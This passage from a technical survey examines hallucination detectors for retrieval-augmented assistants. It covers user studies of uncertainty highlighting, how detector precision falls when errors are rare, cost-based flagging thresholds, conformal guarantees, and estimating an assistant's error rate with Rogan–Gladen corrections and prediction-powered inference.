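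Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers presented with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence signal, which was unrelated to correctness, therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Both effects were small, and the study measured ratings of whole answers, not decisions.

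### Marks based on missing support

In the car experiment, a red word meant only that GPT-3's confidence in it was low. When a grounding detector marks a word, readers who have the documents can check the reason.

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such marks on 104 employees of a technology company. Everyone saw the same answer about Beyoncé's films, roughly half of it wrong, next to a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote the answer and placed the marks by hand, so the marks contained no errors. The six designs marked either words or phrases, in one of three styles: colouring everything from red to green, colouring only the doubtful parts, or adding numerical scores.

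Trust in the system rose from 2.6 out of 7 without marks to between 3.2 and 3.6 with them. For three of the six designs, participants also rated the answer's accuracy easier to judge (4.7 to 4.9, compared with 4.3 without marks). But nobody had to make a decision, and everyone saw the unmarked version first, so the study doesn't show that marks help people catch errors.

Oddly, trust rose when the marks showed that half the answer was wrong. Participants may have credited the system for exposing its mistakes. The 87 people who had doubted the unmarked answer trusted the system more after seeing the marks, while the 17 who had thought it fairly accurate trusted it less.

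*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found the opposite effect on opinions. Showing web search results with the answers helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their ratings of the system. Stated trust can therefore rise or fall when readers are better informed, so it is a poor measure of whether marks work.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured participants' accuracy with RAG answers. Participants saw warnings tailored to the answer, standard warnings or none. Those who saw tailored warnings were the most accurate at every level of hallucination. They were right 100% of the time when the answers had no hallucinations, 89% at the low level and 81% at the high level. This supports specific warnings over general ones, but the experiment did not compare accurate warnings with inaccurate ones.

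Visible flaws can also help readers judge answers, even when they are unmarked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests detecting such inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them, which is close to what a token-level detector does.

### Trusting whatever has no mark

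If an assistant marks some doubtful passages, readers may assume it has checked the rest and found it sound. Researchers who study warning labels on news call this the implied truth effect. When only some false headlines carry a warning, the unmarked ones can seem more believable. A hallucination detector could have the same effect, since every detector misses some errors.

Marking possible errors may make readers less critical of an answer. Leiser and colleagues (2024) studied HILL, an interface that asks ChatGPT to find errors in its own answers and highlights them. In a survey of 17 people, participants said they were less critical of apparent facts from HILL than from plain ChatGPT (3.8 compared with 5.1 out of 7). Leiser and colleagues warn that this could lead to over-reliance when HILL misses an error. The survey was small and didn't ask about unmarked passages separately.

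HILL misses enough errors to mislead readers who take the absence of a mark as approval. On 128 test questions, it marked 24 of ChatGPT's 38 wrong answers and 28 of the 90 right ones. Of the 76 answers it left unmarked, 14 (18%) were wrong.

*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence, from people looking for visual defects in video games. An AI assistant told testers whether it saw a defect, much as a hallucination detector does with text. When the assistant missed a defect, testers who used it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for testers working alone. Testers who had both the assistant and detailed background knowledge were right 35.7% of the time, so guidance on what to look for may prevent this drop in accuracy.

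In the programming study, by contrast, the better marks drew attention to some tokens without making programmers neglect the rest, at least on average. Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. When there were no marks, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. The published averages imply that about 23% of tokens had marks. Without marks, programmers left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged, so they must have left about (79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5)/0.77, or 87%, of the others unchanged, about the same as with marks.

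Results from one program suggest that marks may also lead people to overlook unmarked errors. Deleting the program's only marked character was enough to pass the tests but left the program wrong in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark submitted that version, compared with two of the eleven who saw no marks, and those three finished slightly faster. The numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but a reader of a RAG answer might similarly fix a marked date and overlook the wrong name beside it.

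Marking supported text in green, as well as doubtful text in red, separates checked passages from unchecked ones. But if the detector misses an error and marks it green, the mark encourages readers to trust it. In the car experiment, red and green marks together worked about as well as red alone, but nearly all the wrong figures were marked red, so the experiment hardly tested this risk. In *HoT*, 63 students checked answers about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. They recognised correct answers more often, but they also accepted wrong answers more often.

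A general disclaimer probably wouldn't help much either. When Leiser and colleagues tried one on nine people in an early prototype, seven said it served no purpose, and some said they already knew the information in it.

### Ignoring marks that are often wrong

False marks waste readers' time, and readers who see them often may start to ignore every mark, including the correct ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. One programmer in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues recalled seeing a low-probability mark on every second or third line and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The programmer began ignoring the marks in less than ten minutes, although this is only one person's account.

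Readers can also believe a mark that wrongly flags a correct passage. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance on wrong answers but made people reject more correct ones. An operator who counted only the errors that readers caught would miss these wrongly rejected answers. In the game-testing study, false alarms made little difference to people using the assistant alone, who scored 26.3% compared with 27.3% for those without it.

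These experiments were too short to show how alarm fatigue develops. Participants in the medical study spent an average of about 24 minutes on eight questions, and half the answers they saw were wrong. Someone who uses an assistant every day may see mostly correct answers and a much larger share of false marks, and could respond to the marks quite differently after a month.

Even a perfect detector in a RAG assistant would mark some true statements, because it marks any statement that the documents don't contain. A reader who knows that a marked statement is true may conclude that the detector is unreliable. A label such as "not found in the sources" would at least show the reader what the detector had checked.

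"Low confidence" would be a worse label because readers may interpret it in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer.

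### Words, sentences or links to the source

Readers seem to prefer marks on phrases to marks on single words. Do and colleagues found that 53% of participants preferred phrases and 27% preferred words, although ratings of trust and ease of checking didn't differ significantly between the two. Marking a phrase shows more clearly what is in doubt. In the ultrasound answer, if only "20 and 32" were marked, the reader wouldn't know whether the assistant might have misread the dates for a scan or the dates for the best pictures.

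Villavicencio and colleagues compared scores for words with scores for larger units and measured participants' decisions, but each unit had its own type of score and graphic, so the effect of unit size can't be isolated. Participants who saw a score for each reasoning step opened links less often than those who saw no marks (32% compared with 56%) and searched the web less often (25% compared with 34%), with about the same accuracy. They may have used their time more efficiently, or they may have relied on a persuasive diagram instead of checking independently.

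No single unit of text, such as the word or the sentence, suits every doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long answers. They highlighted single words, sentences and whole passages. Sometimes they highlighted a conflict between two sentences, such as one saying that an object was first detected in 1968 and another saying that people observed it in 1054. Marking only one of those dates would not explain the problem.

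Mei and colleagues then built an interface that ranks the doubtful passages, explains each one and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than plain confidence marks did. The test had no group without marks, so it doesn't show that either kind is better than none. Some of the programmers in the earlier study had asked for this kind of guidance, because they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the line.

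Pointing readers to the source does not always help them judge an answer. When Do and colleagues added reference numbers to the answer, or highlighted the parts of the source it had used, trust rose but people found accuracy harder to judge (3.8, compared with 4.3 without these additions). Participants said the additions overwhelmed and distracted them. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't open links but make more use of evidence placed inside the interface, such as in an expandable panel.

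The most promising design for a RAG assistant is therefore probably one that marks doubtful phrases and lets the reader open the relevant passage beside each one. For the ultrasound answer, the reader would see "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" next to the sentence that gives weeks 24 to 30, and could compare them in seconds. This design combines results from different experiments, none of which tested all of it.

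### How far the results apply to retrieved documents

That design works best for contradictions, because there is a passage to show. For an invented detail, such as a restaurant's happy hour, the assistant can only report that it found no support, and the reader would have to search all the documents to confirm this. Most errors in RAGTruth are of this kind, so checking a typical mark may take much longer than in the car experiment, where participants could ask again, or in the programming study, where they could run tests.

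Readers' expertise may also matter. A lawyer checking a brief is trained to compare a claim with a court opinion, while a customer asking about a refund may not even open the policy. An operator can test marks on its own users by giving them answers with known errors, some with marks and some without, and adding a few false marks to correct text. The test should match the detector's real rates of missed errors and false marks, and record what people decide and how long they take. It should also run for several weeks, because people who trust the marks at first may later ignore them.

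## How accurate must a detector be before its flags are worth acting on?

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how often the assistant errs and on how much harm a false flag does compared with a missed error. When Kovács and Recski's LettuceDetect-large flags an answer in RAGTruth, it is right about 80% of the time. If the assistant got 2% of its answers wrong, the same detector's flags would be right about 14% of the time. Flags that are usually wrong can still be worth acting on if a missed error is harmful enough.

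### Precision when errors are rare

Let p be the prevalence (here the share of answers with unsupported content), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share pr of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

For LettuceDetect-large, Kovács and Recski report a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1% on whole answers, but not f, the share of sound answers flagged. Calculating f also requires the share of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers that are faulty. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the counts for another detector, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, on the same answers. That detector flagged 740 faulty answers and 176 sound ones, missed 203 faulty ones and passed 1,581 sound ones. So 943 answers, or 34.9%, are faulty, and f for LettuceDetect-large is 10.2%. The Llama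 detector has a similar f of 10.0% and a recall of 78.5%.

The scores that Kovács and Recski publish for each task match the whole-number counts below.

| Task (900 answers each) | Faulty answers | Correct flags | False flags | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 120 | 62 | 75% | 8.4% | 66% |
| Business descriptions | 579 | 502 | 53 | 87% | 16.5% | 90% |
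| News summaries | 204 | 114 | 64 | 56% | 9.2% | 64% |
| All | 943 | 736 | 179 | 78% | 10.2% | 80% |

The detector's precision is highest on business descriptions, even though its false-positive rate is also highest there, because nearly two-thirds of the descriptions are faulty. If 2% of the answers in each task were faulty, precision would be 15% on questions, 11% on summaries and 10% on business descriptions.

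The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / f).

With r at 0.78 and f at 0.10, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is faulty by 7.8 at any prevalence. If the prevalence is 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to about 1:6. The table applies the same r and f to four levels of prevalence.

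| Faulty answers | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate needed for 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 81% | 79% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 46% | 58% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 29% | 42% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 14% | 23% | 0.4% |

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are faulty, and a detector correctly flags 1,560 of those but also wrongly flags 9,800 sound answers. To reach 80% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 390, about 25 times fewer. The published scores of SOPO, the best detector on RAGTruth, imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of sound answers, which would give a precision of about 22% when 2% of answers are faulty.

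The detector still separates the answers usefully. Among the 88,640 that it doesn't flag, only 0.5% are faulty, a quarter of the original rate.

Hallucination rates vary widely. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a rate of 4.4% for GPT-4 on RAGTruth's questions, and *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates 21.9% for a deployed Korean financial assistant. With the same detector, about 26% of flags would be correct at GPT-4's rate and about 69% at the Korean assistant's.

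All these figures assume that r and f stay fixed as p changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A better model may make fewer but subtler errors, which would lower recall. Longer documents can raise the false-positive rate. The scores that Chen and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge imply an f of roughly 20% on RAGTruth's questions and 29% on TRIVIA+'s longer documents.

The estimate of f also depends on the labels. On the fuller labels by Yu and colleagues, LettuceDetect has an answer-level F1 of 68.1%. If the number of flags stays the same, this implies an f of only about 5%, but also a recall of only about 53%. At a prevalence of 2%, precision would then be about 18% instead of 14%.

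### How token errors add up

When one flagged token is enough to flag an answer, longer answers are more likely to be falsely flagged. If the token-level false-positive rate is t and errors are independent, the share of clean answers with at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ for answers of n tokens. At a token-level rate of 0.1%, that share is 14% for 150-token answers and 45% for 600-token answers. Keeping it at 0.4% for 150-token answers would require a token-level rate of about 0.003%, or one false flag in every 37,500 supported tokens.

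In practice, false flags cluster. A detector that misjudges a phrase usually flags several neighbouring tokens, and an unusual document may cause several false flags in the same answer. The same number of false flags therefore affects fewer answers than it would if errors were independent. For example, if false flags come in runs of ten, a token-level false-positive rate of 0.1% affects only about 1.5% of clean 150-token answers.

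If we don't know how the flags cluster, the answer-level rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 15%. It would be 0.1% if the detector flagged every token in one clean answer out of a thousand and none in the others, and 15% if no clean answer had more than one false flag. Assuming the flags are independent gives 14%, which is close to the worst case.

False flags can be strongly clustered, as they are for LettuceDetect-large. Its span precision of 65% and recall of 54%, combined with Itkin's count of 5.6% unsupported words, imply that it wrongly flags about 1.7% of supported text. Niu and colleagues give an average answer length of 131 words. If the false flags fell on words independently, about 90% of clean answers of that length would contain at least one, but only about 10% of clean answers do.

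Part of this gap exists because some wrongly flagged text is in faulty answers, for instance where the detector marks a few extra words around a real error. An operator therefore can't calculate the answer-level rate from the token-level rate and has to measure it on whole clean answers. Requiring several flagged tokens in a row would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss a single wrong digit.

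### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose the detector gives an answer a probability q of being faulty, and the operator can either act on it, for example by withholding it, or let it through. Acting on a sound answer costs C_false, and letting a faulty one through costs C_miss. If acting always prevents the loss, the expected cost is (1 − q)C_false when the operator acts and qC_miss when the operator doesn't. Acting is cheaper when

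q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator should withhold any answer with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of containing a hallucination. That includes an answer that is 95% likely to be fine. A threshold of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally harmful.

At the same costs, the 2,000 faulty answers among the 100,000 above cost 40,000 without a detector. If the operator withholds every flagged answer, the 9,800 false alarms cost 9,800 and the 440 misses cost 8,800, for a total of 18,600. The detector more than halves the cost, although 86% of its flags are wrong. If a miss costs only 5, however, the total is 10,000 without the detector and 12,000 with it. The detector breaks even when a miss costs 6.3 times as much as a false alarm.

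Requiring at least 80% precision makes sense only if a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss. That may be true for questions about opening hours, where refusing a good answer annoys the customer and giving a wrong one does little harm. The same minimum would be a strange choice for drug doses, where a wrong answer can seriously hurt someone.

The average precision of the flags shows only whether using the detector is better than not using it. The 4.8% threshold applies to each answer separately. If flags are right 14% of the time on average, those with the lowest scores may still be right less than 4.8% of the time, in which case the operator would do better to ignore them.

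Many actions prevent only part of the loss. If an action works in a fraction e of cases, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + eC_miss). Highlighting is one such action, because readers don't act on every mark. In the car experiment, marks raised the share of correct choices by about 30 percentage points. If e is 0.3, C_false is 1 and C_miss is 20, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 14.3%, so LettuceDetect-large's flags at 2% prevalence would not quite be worth showing.

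Human review has a different cost, because the reviewer spends the same time on an answer whether or not it is faulty. If a check costs c and the reviewer catches a share e of the errors, review is worthwhile when q > c / (eC_miss).

### Turning scores into probabilities

These thresholds apply to calibrated probabilities, and a detector's raw score may not be calibrated. Platt scaling, a common correction, uses labelled answers to fit a and b in q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the raw score. The resulting probability q matches the observed frequencies more closely.

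A detector calibrated on one set of answers is not calibrated on a set with fewer errors. Suppose a detector's probabilities for whole answers are correct on RAGTruth, where 35% of answers are faulty, and an operator uses it on an assistant that gets 2% of answers wrong. If sound and faulty answers each have the same distribution of scores in both sets, the operator can correct the odds by multiplying them by (2/98) / (35/65), or 0.038. An original probability of 50% then becomes 3.7%, and one of 90% becomes 25%. To act at a true probability of 4.8%, the operator would set the threshold at an original probability of 57%.

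Checking the correction still requires labels, and many of them when the predicted probabilities are low. Among 400 answers with a 4.8% predicted probability of being faulty, about 19 should be faulty, and labeling all 400 would still leave a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

### What a conformal guarantee requires

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from labelled examples and doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose an operator has 99 faulty answers and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The operator sorts the 99 by detector score and flags every new answer that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest. If the next faulty answer is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance of happening.

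The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, and the reasoning behind it works for any score, even a random one. A detector with random scores would meet the guarantee by flagging about 95% of all answers, including sound ones.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that scores an answer mainly by its similarity to its source documents. The target was to catch 95% of faulty answers. On RAGTruth, the detector caught 94.5% of them but also flagged 87.7% of the sound answers. On HaluEval, it flagged every sound answer. Sinha calls a guarantee of catching 95% of faulty answers "operationally meaningless" when so many sound answers are flagged too.

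GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, flagged 7% of HaluEval's sound answers but caught only 67% of the faulty ones. At the same recall, similarity scores would have flagged about 78% of the sound answers. The problem therefore lies in the similarity scores, not in conformal prediction. An operator could equally well apply conformal prediction to a detector such as LettuceDetect, though Sinha did not test a detector trained on RAGTruth's labels.

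For token-level detection, a miss can be partial. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024 and which *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines for language models, covers this case. For each of n faulty answers, let Lᵢ(β) be the share of its unsupported tokens that the detector misses at a threshold of β. The operator picks the highest β for which

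[L₁(β) + … + Lₙ(β) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The average share missed in future faulty answers is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next answer. With an α of 10% and 99 answers, the missed shares can total at most 9, and with fewer than nine answers, no threshold qualifies. Unlike the pooled span scores on RAGTruth, this method counts each answer equally, so missing a wrong digit that is an answer's only error counts as much as missing a whole invented paragraph in another.

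These guarantees have several conditions:

- **The new answers must resemble the labelled ones.** The technical term is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new answers together would make no statistical difference. A new model, prompt or search component can break it.
- **The labels must be right.** If annotators overlook the same errors that the detector misses, the measured recall will be too high.
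- **The promise concerns an average.** *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises conformal methods for this. LettuceDetect-large's overall recall of 78% on RAGTruth, for example, combines 87% on business descriptions with 56% on news summaries.
- **The labelled sample must be large enough.** The 5% miss rate is also an average over possible samples. With one particular set of 99 faulty answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

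Collecting faulty answers takes the most labeling. At a prevalence of 2%, an operator would have to label about 5,000 random answers to find 99 faulty ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), which uses conformal risk control to set a minimum recall for short answers, also calibrates only on hallucinated answers. Limiting false alarms takes less labeling because sound answers are plentiful. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.4%, the operator need only collect 249 sound answers and flag any new answer that scores higher than all of them. However, recall at that threshold could be very low.

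### A recent test on retrieved documents

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied conformal prediction to assistants that search up to three times before answering. Their software splits each answer into separate claims, scores each claim by its similarity to the retrieved documents, and deletes those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold to give a 90% or 95% probability, for example, that every claim left in an answer is supported.

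The method met its targets almost exactly. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the question set. With filtering at the 95% target, 96% to 97% were. But an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, and only 10% to 51% of answers still had any claims. The software kept 4% to 31% of the claims.

The table compares two sets of questions, both answered by GPT-4o-mini.

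| Target | Natural Questions: answers with any claims left | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: answers with any claims left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

A stricter target makes the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it mostly removes answers. At the 95% target, of every 100 people who asked a question, about 90 would get no answer, 6 would get a fully supported answer, and 3 or 4 would get one with an unsupported claim. For a user who sees an answer, the relevant figure is 72% rather than the headline 96%.

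Each set had only 60 questions, 30 of them for calibration. With so few, meeting the 95% target meant using the highest of the 30 candidate thresholds, so one unsupported claim with a high score could set the threshold for every answer. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether their claims were supported, so the true rates may differ.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the conditions fail. Calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering those of a smaller open model could push the share of fully supported answers below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also reduced that share sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

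Small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another have matched or beaten large language models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation. A reliable filter needs a score that separates true claims from false ones, but not necessarily a large model to produce it.

### Requirements for each use

No single F1 threshold suits every use, because F1 changes with the share of answers that are faulty. At the same recall and false-positive rate, LettuceDetect-large has an F1 of 79% when 35% of answers are faulty and 23% when 2% are. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, even when one kind of mistake matters more, so a detector with 14% precision and 78% recall has the same F1 as one with those figures reversed. A team with time to review many answers would want the high recall, while a company that blocks flagged answers about opening hours would want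 the high precision.

It also seems that no regulator has published an accuracy requirement, and no operator a target, that would settle the question. Chen and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, find that detectors fall short of "practically desirable performance" but don't define that level numerically. Sinha calls a false-positive rate of 57% unacceptable for production and treats 7% as a success, but doesn't derive a limit between the two. Rehman and Yeh advise choosing a target based on how many empty answers and how much lost information the application can tolerate.

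The requirements below are therefore illustrations, not standards. They assume that 2% of answers are faulty and that detectors have the same recall and false-positive rates as on RAGTruth. All rates are for whole answers.

| Use | Error that matters most | Illustrative requirement and its assumptions | Current detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, minor harm | False flags, which withhold good answers | f of at most 1% with recall of at least 50%, if a false alarm costs as much as a miss | Not met at published thresholds: f is about 6% for SOPO and 10% for LettuceDetect-large |
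| Blocking, serious harm | Misses | Recall of at least 95% with f of at most 20%, if a miss costs more than ten times as much as a false alarm | Not met: prompted GPT-4-turbo (2024) has a recall of 98% but an f of about 59%, and Sinha's detector has 94.5% and 88% |
| Rewriting | False flags, which expose correct text to changes | Precision above 12.5%, if the rewriter fixes 70% of real errors and spoils 10% of correct answers | Barely met: LettuceDetect-large has 14% |
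| Review queue | Misses, because nobody checks unflagged answers | Recall of at least 75% and precision of at least 10%, if reviewers can read ten answers for each error they find | Met: LettuceDetect-large has 78% and 14% |
| Highlighting | False marks, which readers may learn to ignore | Precision of at least 50%, if readers stop trusting marks that are usually wrong | Not met: LettuceDetect-large has 14% |

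The review queue is the easiest use to justify. Reviewers would read about seven flagged answers for every error they found, compared with 50 if they picked answers at random. Rewriting is much harder to justify. In 100,000 answers, the software would fix about 1,090 errors and introduce about 980 new ones, so a slightly worse rewriter would introduce more errors than it fixed. Rewriting would also leave in place the 440 errors that the detector missed.

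The 50% precision threshold for highlighting is a guess, since no experiment has established how many false marks readers will tolerate. LettuceDetect-large would reach it if about 11% of the assistant's answers were faulty. Highlighting is therefore easiest to justify for an assistant that often makes mistakes. If the assistant improved, a larger share of the marks would be false, and they might no longer be worth showing.

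## How accurate must a detector be to track an assistant's error rate?

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge single answers may still show whether an assistant is getting worse. At a 2% error rate, about six in seven of LettuceDetect-large's flags would be wrong. But if the detector makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate every month, more flags mean more errors, so constant accuracy matters more for monitoring than high accuracy.

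### From flags to an error rate

As before, p is the share of answers that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Let q now be the share of all answers that the detector flags. Correct and false flags add up to

q = pr + (1 − p)f,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that judge answers. The correction fails when r equals f, because the detector then flags faulty and sound answers equally often, so q does not depend on p.

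With r at 0.78 and f at 0.10, a true error rate of 2% gives a flagged share of 11.4%, and a rate of 4% gives 12.7%. The number of answers needed in each period to detect that doubling is roughly

n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²,

which comes to about 9,000. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. LettuceDetect could check 9,000 answers in about five minutes.

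The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The last column gives the rise in f that would produce the same increase in flags if the assistant did not change.

| Detector | r | f | Flagged at 2% and 4% faulty | Answers needed per period | Rise in f that looks like a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who make no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 2.0%, 4.0% | 1,140 | – |
| Strict threshold (invented) | 50% | 1% | 2.0%, 3.0% | 3,900 | 1% to 2.0% |
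| SOPO | 82% | 6% | 7.5%, 9.0% | 5,200 | 6% to 7.6% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 78% | 10% | 11.4%, 12.7% | 9,000 | 10% to 11.4% |
| Weak detector (invented) | 55% | 30% | 30.5%, 31.0% | 134,000 | 30% to 30.5% |

Even the weak detector could reveal a doubling of the error rate on a busy service, but only if its false-positive rate changed by much less than half a percentage point. The strict detector misses half of all errors but still needs fewer answers than LettuceDetect-large to reveal the doubling, because its false alarms add so little noise. The best threshold for monitoring may therefore be higher than the best one for catching individual errors. An operator who stores the raw scores can apply both thresholds.

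Measuring the error rate is harder than detecting a change in it. If the operator estimates f from 400 sound answers, the margin of error is about three points either way in f and more than four in p, so an estimate of 2% for p would mean very little. Reducing the margin in p to one point would take about 7,000 labelled sound answers. Misestimating recall matters much less when errors are rare. If the operator assumed r was 78% when it was really 68%, a true error rate of 2% would be estimated as 1.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the labelled sample that narrows it.

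The formula gives a negative rate when q is below f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. The paper used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. Its estimate of f, 3.2%, comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Its intervals include this uncertainty, but the paper has to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

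A flagged share of zero doesn't show that the error rate is low either. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 scripted test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a gate never flags anything, no correction to its flagged share can recover the error rate.

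The cause was mostly a faulty connection between the language model and the gate. The model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending answers with known errors through the whole system and checking that it counts them.

### When the detector changes and the assistant doesn't

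If LettuceDetect-large's false-positive rate rose from 10% to 11.4%, the flagged share would rise from 11.4% to 12.7%, just as it would if the assistant's error rate had doubled. Collecting more answers would only make the operator more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the assistant had become less accurate.

Ordinary changes can cause such drift. A prompt that asks for a friendlier tone may lead the assistant to add phrases that no document supports. A new product line may bring in manuals full of tables. A new model may phrase sound answers in ways the detector hasn't encountered, and a cloud provider may update the detector itself. *RAGScope* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a detector fitted to other collections ranked RAGTruth's answers far worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.22.

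Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when someone reuses one model's r and f for another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (r − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

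| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one r and f for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate r and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the estimate worse and still gave the wrong direction with high confidence. An operator who replaces the assistant's model and keeps the old r and f takes the same risk. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. This judge was unusually poor, and it was judging correctness rather than grounding. But in mathematics, where the judge did better and its measured quality did not differ significantly between the two models,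 the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind a practically equal model.

Rerunning a detector on a fixed set of labelled answers would reveal one source of drift, a change in the detector itself. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe a similar practice at Stanford's hospitals, which rerun a labelled test set for each automated task whenever the underlying language model changes. Rerunning the old answers wouldn't show how accurate the detector is on a new assistant's answers, so people have to label some of those too.

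### Audit samples and prediction-powered inference

The simplest and most dependable way to measure the error rate is to have people label a random sample of all the period's answers, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the flags. The share of faulty answers in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate, however badly the detector performs.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the detector's output on the rest of the traffic to make this estimate more precise. In the later version, PPI++, the estimate is

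p̂ = y + λ(q_all − q_audit),

where y is the share of audited answers that people found faulty, q_all is the flagged share of all traffic and q_audit is the flagged share of the audited answers. If the audit happens to contain fewer flagged answers than the traffic does, it probably contains too few faulty ones as well, and the last term makes up for that.

Suppose the flagged share has risen from 11.4% to 12.7%, and the error rate calculated with the Rogan–Gladen correction has doubled to 4%. People audit 1,000 random answers, 110 of which the detector had flagged, and find that 20 are faulty. With λ at 0.12, the estimated error rate is 2.0% + 0.12 × (12.7% − 11.0%), or 2.2%, with a margin of error of a little under one point. Since 4% is well outside that range, the operator should suspect that the detector has drifted.

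The original PPI sets λ to 1, which gives the flags too much weight when most of them are false. Fiedler gives the best value as approximately p(1 − p)(r − f) / [q(1 − q)], or 0.13 for LettuceDetect-large at a 2% error rate. The table compares the margins of error from 1,000 labels when the true rate is 2% and the unlabelled traffic is very large.

| Use of the 1,000 labels | Margin of error, in points |
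|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the detector | 0.9 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 1.9 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Separate samples: 386 flagged and 614 unflagged answers, weighted by their share of traffic | 0.6 |

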